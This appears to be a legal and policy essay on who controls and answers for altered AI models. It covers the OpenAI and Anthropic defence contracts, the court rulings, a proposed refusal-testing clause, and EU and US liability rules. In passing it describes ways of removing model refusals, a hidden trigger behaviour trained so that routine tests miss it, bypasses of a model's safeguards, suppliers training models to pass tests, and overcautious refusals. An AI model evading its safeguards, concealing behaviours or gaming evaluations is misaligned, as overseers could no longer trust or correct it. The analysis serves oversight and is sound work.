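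OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety system, which both strengthens and weakens the promise. The department can't order OpenAI to switch off a classifier, but OpenAI could loosen one and still be running a safety system of its own choosing. OpenAI says it won't deploy models without guardrails, but that commitment doesn't specify how strong the guardrails must be.

It is also unclear who could hold OpenAI to the promise. The department, the other party to the contract, has little reason to complain if a model refuses less than expected. The people most likely to complain, such as Americans worried about surveillance, are not parties to the contract. In practice, the promise is a limit OpenAI sets on what it supplies, and only OpenAI is likely to enforce it.

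The public knows the contract mainly from OpenAI's account. The clauses OpenAI quotes all concern what the department may do with the system. The sentence about safety-trained models comes from OpenAI's description of the deployment, which it lists as part of the agreement without quoting any contract wording. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a news site published an internal memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival hours after losing the department's business, and outsiders have no good way to check whether he was right.

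### The "any lawful use" clause

In a January memorandum, Hegseth directed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in its AI contracts. OpenAI's contract has a version of this provision. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the use must be consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

OpenAI could accept this provision and still promise a safety-trained model. If a classifier blocked an analyst's lawful request, OpenAI could say that the contract permitted the request but did not require the model to comply. The department could reply that permission for all lawful purposes means little if the supplier can block any of them. Both could cite the phrase about safety protocols, since the quoted clause doesn't specify whose protocols count.

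OpenAI's contractual limits are also looser than Anthropic's two bans. Anthropic prohibited lethal autonomous warfare outright, whereas OpenAI's contract prohibits using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department might be able to narrow this limit by changing its own policy.

OpenAI disagrees and says the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today. The published wording only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives the date of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but the limit on directing weapons has no date.

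OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a model on the device. This is an obstacle for a drone that may lose its connection, but less of one for a weapon with a reliable link to a data centre, so "cannot" seems too strong.

On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment on surveillance. Under the amendment, the department shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, which rules out "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

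This is a considerable improvement on the original clause, which prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap. The California court's order quotes Anthropic's earlier concern that Claude could end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". An analyst who collected that extra information unintentionally would not obviously have broken OpenAI's amended terms.

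The General Services Administration's draft AI clause for its contractors, as first proposed in March 2026, went further than an "any lawful use" provision. It would have barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. A vendor could comply with a lawful-use provision by deleting sentences from its usage policy, but to comply with this draft it might also have had to retrain the model.

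Such a rule would be hard to apply because a model's weights don't list its refusals by reason. A model might decline to estimate a drug dose because its developer disapproves, because the model tends to get doses wrong, or because its training made it overcautious about the subject. Only the first reason is clearly a vendor's policy, and the refusal might read the same in all three cases.

### What the California court found about control

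Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. The San Francisco case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or otherwise subvert it.

The department's case relied on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also warned that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

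On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that a deployed Claude model is static. Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and can change Claude only by supplying a newly trained replacement, which the department tests first. The usage limits existed only in the contract.

These facts came from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government didn't rebut them, and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument. But no trial tested his account, and the court said it did not need the declaration to reach its conclusion. Other courts are therefore free to examine the technology for themselves.

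The court's main reason under § 3252 was that the law concerns covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. The court also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had failed to notify the company before acting. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

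The court considered Anthropic's ability to shape the next version of Claude an ordinary feature of buying technology from a company. It observed that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. It did not find that Anthropic had lost all control over Claude's future behaviour.

### What the D.C. Circuit held

The future version was central to the other case, Anthropic's challenge in Washington to a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which Anthropic's opening brief describes as a "different statutory authority". The provision is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Congress gave the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to review decisions under it.

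The government's argument had changed by the time the court ruled. Whitford (2026), in *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation*, reports that the government's May brief relied on the opacity and fast pace of model development and on the loss of trust. Anthropic later complained in its request for a rehearing, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the department had dropped its claim about remote access and adopted a new "true concern", that the company can "make modifications before the deployment of each new version".

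Two of the three judges seemed receptive at the hearing in May. "This is a fundamental black box," said Judge Neomi Rao, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable". The California court later treated this opacity as common to all AI models, and so no reason to single out Anthropic.

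On 25 September Katsas and Rao ruled for the department, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The 2018 law applies where someone might "manipulate" a product in a way that stops it from working. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

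Anthropic had argued that it has no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Freezing the current version would have protected the department from new training but left it with an increasingly outdated model.

The majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two contract bans could not cause this by themselves, because they did not affect what Claude computed. The worry makes more sense as a prediction that Anthropic, being so attached to its limits, might train them into the next version. That is possible, since developers routinely train models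 to refuse things. But the California court had found no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and a refusal that Anthropic announced in advance would not be sabotage.

Henderson read the law more narrowly. Because its list of threats includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, she thought "manipulate" should likewise cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

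Her warning has some force because every developer shapes its models through training. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). OpenAI's arrangement seems to fit the majority's definition at least as well as Anthropic's did, because OpenAI can intervene while the department is using the system.

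| | Claude on the department's systems | OpenAI's models under the February agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer change the safeguards during use? | No | Yes, it runs and updates the classifiers |
| Can the developer check how the department uses the model? | Not directly, and it can't view the prompts | OpenAI says it can verify that its red lines hold |
| What does the contract rule out? | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Deliberate domestic surveillance, and some uses that existing law or policy already restricts |

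Anthropic asked for stricter contract terms than OpenAI did, but it had almost no technical control, while OpenAI kept much more. If control over a model were the only problem, OpenAI would have been the greater risk. The majority itself said the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, which OpenAI had largely accepted.

Both rulings may change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the panel or the full court, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggest that it had different threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November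 that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then. The government was likely to appeal the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

Neither court decided whether two versions of Claude are one product, and neither needed to, since the question before them was whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. The California court's finding that a "new model" must replace the old one could suggest that they are two products. The D.C. Circuit's description of Anthropic manipulating Claude through successive versions could suggest a single product that changes over time.

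The rulings also conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. On the technology, the California court described what Anthropic can do to a copy of the model the department already has, while the D.C. Circuit was concerned with the next copy the department would receive.

### How new is a replacement model?

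Anthropic has to train a new model to change Claude, but the training can be brief. It could fine-tune a copy of the existing weights and deliver the resulting file. Going by the Kimi K2.5 experiment, repeating the pretraining would cost several thousand times as much.

Ramasamy contrasted Claude with conventional software, which a company can update. The contrast is useful, but the important difference is how easily an engineer can tell what a change does, not how much the change costs. An engineer can compare two versions of an ordinary program line by line and often work out what a patch does, whereas comparing two files of weights shows which numbers changed but very little about how the model will now behave. The department therefore has to test a replacement Claude again, even if the fine-tuning took an afternoon.

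The department's protection against unwanted changes therefore comes from its control over installation and testing, rather than from the price of training. That control protects well against a change that affects many answers, but less well against one that appears only in rare conditions. The marker-phrase experiment in *Fool's Gold* showed that a developer can train in a behaviour that routine tests would mostly miss. The D.C. Circuit's concern about future versions is reasonable to that extent, though it applies to every developer.

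The finding that deployed models are static covers only what Anthropic can do to models on the department's systems. A cloud provider or contractor with access to the weights could still fine-tune the model, and one with access to its internal activity could steer it.

A developer that hosts its own model has even more ways to change it. *Shankar Sivarajan's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which describes safeguards that "will not be visible to the user". These limit the model's effectiveness by modifying prompts, steering the model or training a small set of additional weights. A customer who asked only whether the main weights had changed would not learn about any of these safeguards.

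The passage gives a buyer good reason to ask about everything that affects the model's answers, and to want the reply in the contract. Sivarajan thinks it makes the case for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk "obvious", but that goes too far, because the safeguards belong to a commercial service and Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is on the department's classified systems.

### A clause that someone could check

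OpenAI's promise would be easier to check if the contract identified the model, set limits on its refusals, required notice of changes and banned unapproved ones. The clause below, with illustrative numbers, could do this.

A contract for a safety-trained model could require the supplier to provide only the configuration listed in a schedule, which would identify the weights, any additional weights, the system prompt and each classifier by cryptographic hash, and record any steering and refusal settings. The configuration would have to refuse at least 95% of 1,000 test requests for uses the contract forbids, and no more than 5% of 1,000 lawful requests typical of the buyer's work. An evaluator acceptable to both parties would run these tests before deployment and every three months afterwards. The supplier would have to give 30 days' notice of any change to the configuration, the evaluator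 would repeat the tests, and the buyer could keep the old version until the new one passed. The supplier could change a classifier immediately to stop an attack, but would have to give notice within 24 hours. Except under these rules for changes, neither party could fine-tune the model, edit its weights, add weights to it or steer it, or let anyone else do so. If the configuration met the refusal limits, a refusal would not breach the buyer's right to use the system for any lawful purpose.

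A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so an evaluator can confirm which file is running even if they can't interpret it. But the hash doesn't show whether a change matters, since rounding the weights would also change the hash while barely affecting the answers. Under paragraph 3, a new hash is therefore a reason to give notice and retest, not proof of wrongdoing.

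The number of test requests affects how often a good model fails by bad luck. If a model refuses a share *p* of all such requests, its score on a random sample of *n* requests typically varies by about:

*√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

If a model refuses 97% of forbidden requests, the standard error of its measured refusal rate is 1.7 percentage points in a test of 100 requests and about 0.5 points in a test of 1,000. The model would score below the 95% limit about 8% of the time in the smaller test, and less than once in 1,000 runs of the larger one. Either test would easily catch a model whose refusal rate had fallen to 5%, as Kimi K2.5's did.

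The evaluator should use new requests for each test and keep them secret, since a supplier could otherwise train the model to pass. The test can cover only requests that look forbidden. For example, an order to match phone numbers with addresses may be legal for one list of people and illegal for another, and the model may have no information that distinguishes the two. For uses like this, the buyer would still need rules for its staff and someone to audit them.

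The limit on refusing lawful requests protects the buyer. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. An agreed limit would have given the agency and Anthropic a way to decide whether those refusals were a defect or part of what the agency had bought.

The results from Domingues and colleagues showed that refusal rates are a poor measure of a model's values. A careful buyer would also test for deception, check the quality of the model's ordinary work, and compare each new version with the last on subjects the supplier did not mean to change.

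Paragraph 4 lists several kinds of alteration because a ban on fine-tuning alone would still allow other changes to the model. Arditi and colleagues, for example, removed refusals by editing the weights directly, without any training. The ban binds both parties because the supplier could tighten the model's restrictions without telling the buyer, and a buyer with access to the weights could loosen them without telling the supplier.

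A clause like this would also have addressed part of the department's worry about future versions of Claude, because the department could have kept the old version until a replacement passed. Both laws that Hegseth used deal with whether less intrusive measures are available, and such a clause would have been one to consider. The California court found no sign that the department had seriously considered any. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine each use of Claude by each major contractor.

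OpenAI might resist the clause because it would lose some of its "full discretion" over the safety system. It could still tighten or loosen its classifiers, but it would have to tell the department and stay within the agreed limits. The parties could also publish the refusal rates while keeping the test requests secret, which would give outsiders some evidence that the department was getting a safety-trained model.

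## When does altering a model make a new one in law, and who answers for it?

A contract can settle who may change a model, but it binds only the parties that sign it. Someone injured by an altered model has usually signed nothing, and a regulator needs to know which company to hold responsible. Some rules are based on the size of a change, usually measured in computing power, and others on its effect, such as a new purpose or a higher risk. Removing refusals can take very little computing power and still make a model much more dangerous, so the choice of measure often determines whether the altered model counts as new and who is responsible for it.

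### A third of the original training

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in Europe under its own name. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale dangers to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

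The Act does not specify when somebody who alters another company's model becomes a provider too. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both have to comply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the altered model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

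The Commission accepts six operations per weight per token as a rule of thumb for estimating that computing power. The example below applies the rule to a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text and later fine-tuned on 10 million tokens.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | 6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations |
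| Fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Threshold ÷ fine-tuning | 2.1 × 10²⁴ ÷ 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 500,000 |

With the GPU speed and rental price from the Kimi K2.5 comparison, the fine-tuning would cost about $6, and reaching the threshold would cost about $2.9 million.

The number of weights appears in both calculations, so it cancels out. Someone who trains the whole model reaches the threshold after a third as many tokens as the developer used, here 5 trillion. Ten million tokens is a generous estimate for removing refusals, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples. The weight edit that Arditi and colleagues described involves no training, so it counts as zero on this measure.

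A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The model in the example took less than 10²⁵ operations to train, so unless it counted as a systemic-risk model for some other reason, the lower threshold would apply. That is about a sixtieth of the threshold based on the original figure, but the fine-tuning would still be almost 8,000 times too small to reach it.

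The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The one-third test is a stand-in for the effect the Commission cares about, and a poor one when the change is to a model's refusals. Someone who removed nearly all the refusals from a model that knew how to make biological weapons would arguably have changed its systemic risk a great deal, however little computing power they used. The guidelines allow this argument, because the test is only indicative and the Commission says it will assess each case. The argument is harder to make under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing power.

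There is a reasonable case for leaving the original developer responsible. A provider can't avoid the systemic-risk rules by arguing that its safeguards make a capable model safe. The Commission considers that the model still poses the risk and that the provider must keep managing it. The Commission also justifies shifting duties to large-scale modifiers partly by saying that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how they would change the risk, but any developer that releases an open-weight model can foresee that somebody will strip its refusals. The drawback is that whoever strips them and distributes the result has no duties as a model provider, not even to document the change.

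When a developer changes its own model, the amount of computing doesn't matter. The Commission treats it as the same model whatever the provider does to it after the main pretraining run starts. If Anthropic retrained Claude to drop every refusal, it would still be the same model under the guidelines. GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra would also be one model if they came from the same pretraining run, even though their weights, skills and customers differ. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights, which would usually be the developer.

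### Measuring behaviour instead

The Commission could have chosen a more direct measure. In a study for its research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, proposed comparing how the two versions perform. They accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, and leave the threshold to policymakers. Their preferred method scores both versions on a set of broad abilities and adds up the differences:

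*d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + … + |Cₙ − Cₙ′|*

Here each *C* is the original model's score on one ability, and each *C′* is the altered model's score on the same ability. If the regulator always compared the altered model with the original, a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting a large change into small steps in the same direction, because the steps would add up.

However, this measure would barely register the loss of a model's refusals. When Dombrowski and colleagues erased the refusal direction in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, its biology score rose by one point and the quality of its ordinary answers fell by one, for a distance of two. Its compliance with dangerous biology questions rose by 98 points. Pacchiardi and colleagues would use different ability scores, but any set without a measure of willingness to comply would have the same gap. They acknowledge that a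 model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same. They suggest measuring propensities too, but leave that to future work.

They also count steering as leaving the model unmodified. But a test of behaviour should treat steering and an equivalent edit to the weights alike, since the model gives the same answers either way.

### Substantial modification in Europe

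The AI Act has a different test for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, human oversight and risk management. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs another assessment.

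*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. It also says that changes to safeguards, such as replacing guardrails or reconfiguring filters, can alter a system's risk enough to affect compliance.

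Removing refusals could therefore be a substantial modification, depending on what the refusals did. Suppose the model in a recruitment system declines to guess applicants' health from their CVs, and the provider relied on this when it assessed the risk of discrimination. Removing that refusal would probably qualify, even if it took one edit and no training. Removing the same model's refusal to write malware might not affect recruitment, but the company would have to check, because Fafuła found that this kind of edit can change a model's judgment on tasks it never refused.

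If a provider's initial assessment covers a version with fewer refusals, switching to that version later is not a substantial modification. CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice, since a broad initial assessment takes more work but leaves less to reassess later.

This test mostly doesn't apply to ordinary chatbots. They are not high-risk systems, so nobody has assessed them against the high-risk requirements, and there is no baseline for judging a change. Someone who removes a chatbot's refusals and sells it for general use has not substantially modified a high-risk system. If they sell it for marking exams, the new purpose makes them the provider of a high-risk system, not the missing refusals. The Act also excludes AI supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Claude Gov.

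When a modifier becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system but still has to help. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, this help includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by adding a sentence that clearly specifies that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

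The EU postponed these rules in 2026, and they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as substantial.

One rule based on what a system does already applies. Since December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Someone who removed an image generator's safeguards against such content could turn a lawful system into a banned one with very little computing.

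### Substantial modification in California

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses size to decide which models it covers and something closer to effect to decide when a developer has to report. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

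SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", so large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, in effect set their own test for when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law requires them to explain that test in their published safety frameworks.

If Anthropic released a version of Claude without refusals, a test under which this was not a substantial change would be hard to defend. One of the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses is a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and refusals help prevent this. But a developer might reasonably decide that a small adjustment, such as letting the model answer more questions about drug doses, did not need a new report.

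An outsider who removes a frontier model's refusals probably has no duties under SB 53. A model's total computing power is cumulative, so a fine-tuned frontier model could have more than 10²⁶ operations behind it, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. Someone who spent $500 altering another company's model would have used far less than that.

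A separate California law has a broader test. It requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data when they release a system to Californians or substantially modify one (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). A substantial modification is any update, including fine-tuning, that materially changes a system's functionality or performance. Removing nearly all of a model's refusals would probably qualify. But the duty is light, and someone who edited the weights directly might have no new training data to disclose.

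### One export order for two versions

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

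The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration feared hostile users could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models.

Anthropic objected that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos-level models. In its tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same software flaws as Fable. If that is right, keeping Fable from foreigners denied them little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a stake in the result, and the tests covered only what the researchers had reported. The government could reasonably have worried that there were other ways around the safeguards, some of which would give access to much more.

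On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

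The order covered both Fable and Mythos, which suggests, but does not establish, that the government regarded them as one model. Covering both makes most sense if the government was concerned with the underlying model, because a way around Fable's safeguards reveals little about Mythos, which lacked some of those safeguards by design. But the government did not publish its reasoning, and it may have had separate worries about Mythos. The way the controls ended supports treating them as two products. Mythos, the less restricted version, came back first, for selected users, and Fable came back after a change to its classifiers that did not alter the underlying model.

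### Liability in Europe

The Commission's one-third test does not apply to liability. If an altered model injures someone in the EU, the main law will be the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. It makes manufacturers pay for injury, property damage and data loss caused by defective products, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness.

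Under the directive, a modifier becomes the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If product safety law defines a substantial modification, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, that definition applies. Otherwise, as for most chatbots, a change is substantial if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

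Removing refusals can easily increase the risk, but it is harder to say whether the developer foresaw the change. OpenAI tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss before releasing the model. Someone who later removed the refusals could argue that OpenAI's risk assessment had foreseen this, so the modification was not substantial and OpenAI was still the only manufacturer. That result would be perverse, because a developer could then avoid liability by not assessing the risk. A court could prevent this by reading "foreseen" to mean a change that the manufacturer planned for and accepted, rather than one it only identified as a danger.

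A modifier who counts as the manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that the defect is in a part of the product the modification didn't affect. This defence works well for a car with a new engine and faulty brakes, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model and alter its behaviour on subjects the modifier never meant to touch. Even a modifier who trained only a small set of additional weights would struggle to use it, since every answer would depend on the original weights as well as the added ones.

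The original developer may also have to pay if its own version was defective. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. But the developer has a defence if the defect probably arose after the model left its control. It could naturally argue this when someone else has removed the model's refusals.

A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and gives the model away may not be liable under the directive, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds that version into a paid product would be liable for the product.

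### Liability in the United States

Product liability in the US is mostly state law, and courts have not settled how far it applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot service Character.AI to proceed, treating the app as a product for claims about its design. If courts extend this to models, developers will probably rely on the defence of substantial alteration, since the traditional rule makes a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change.

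Three cases from New York's highest court show how the defence could apply to a model's refusals. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a 17-year-old worker injured his hand reaching through it. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew about such holes. The court still ruled that the manufacturer was not responsible for a third party's destruction of a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

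*Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) concerned a forklift truck with a removable overhead guard. The court let the claim go to trial because a jury could find that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the truck to work without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder injured a grocery worker after someone removed its guard. The court held that a manufacturer can have a duty to warn about a foreseeable modification even when it is not liable for the design.

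An open-weight model with trained refusals is closer to the machine in *Robinson*, because its developer supplies it with the refusals in place and intends them to stay. A developer that offers its own setting for turning refusals off is closer to the forklift maker. The duty to warn would do little to protect against someone who removes a model's refusals on purpose, since that person already knows what they were for.

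### Does easy removal make the developer liable?

Removing a model's refusals costs little and is common, so no developer could credibly claim to be surprised by it. In New York, foreseeability alone would not make the developer liable for the design, but some other states give it more weight. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), for example, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could be liable for an injury from an altered machine if the alteration was foreseeable and a flaw in the original design also helped cause it.

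The reason a model lost its refusals should matter too. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on harmless customer-service data, which accidentally weakens its refusals, and the model then encourages a customer to harm himself. The company was using the model much as the developer expected, so the developer has a weak case for blaming the alteration, particularly if the developer gave no warning. By contrast, someone who strips the refusals to get help making a poison is deliberately defeating a safety feature. The EU directive considers a product's reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and making poison does not fit that description well.

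A claimant would have a better argument if the developer could have made the removal harder. In many US states, a claimant who alleges a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. *Deep Ignorance* would help, because it found that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data took little compute and did no detectable harm to other abilities. A developer that released an unfiltered model would have to explain why it hadn't done the same. It could answer that the experiment used only small models, or that its customers needed the biology. Tamper-resistant training would be a less convincing alternative, since independent researchers have repeatedly defeated it.

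### What open-weight licences add

Developers of open-weight models can't stop people from altering their copies, but they can forbid it in the licence. Some do, while others give nearly complete freedom.

| Licence terms | Used for | Do they forbid removing safeguards? | What else do they require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama licence and use policy | Llama 3.2 | Yes, if done intentionally | The name of a distributed model built on Llama must begin with "Llama" |
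| Google's Gemma terms and use policy | Gemma 3 | They forbid attempts to circumvent "safety filters" | Distributors must pass on the restrictions and mark modified files |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss and many Qwen models | No | Distributors must mark modified files |
| Modified MIT licence | Kimi K2.5 | No | Very large commercial users must display the model's name |

Meta's policy forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Read literally, this covers researchers who remove refusals to study them. Google's policy is less clear about trained refusals, because the word it uses, "filter", could mean only a separate system that checks requests or answers. Google also forbids deliberately making Gemma violate Google's use policy, which would cover many uses of a model whose refusals have been removed.

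Someone who distributes a fine-tuned Llama model without refusals breaks Meta's ban on removing safeguards, but the licence still requires them to include "Llama" in the model's name. Buyers can therefore tell from the name where the model came from, but not whether it still has its refusals.

European law gives developers some reason not to ban the removal of safeguards. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from several documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone modify the model, which the European Commission interprets as being free to alter it without payment "or other restrictions". However, the Commission allows proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses. A developer could therefore probably forbid people to use its model to attack a power grid and keep the exemption, but might lose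 the exemption by forbidding them to remove the model's refusals. Meta's licence would fail for another reason, since it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

The licence may also affect who counts as the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. A modification is within the original manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it. Meta can point to its ban as evidence that it did not consent. Alibaba releases many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which gives everyone permission to modify them, and a claimant could argue that this permission includes removing refusals. A court might hesitate to treat a general copyright permission as consent to every alteration. According to the directive's preamble, merely making it technically possible to connect another component is not consent, and a judge could apply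 the same reasoning to modifications.

The directive bars manufacturers from using a licence or any other contract to limit their liability to injured people. A developer that has paid compensation could still try to recover it by suing a modifier who broke the licence, if it could find the modifier and the modifier could pay.
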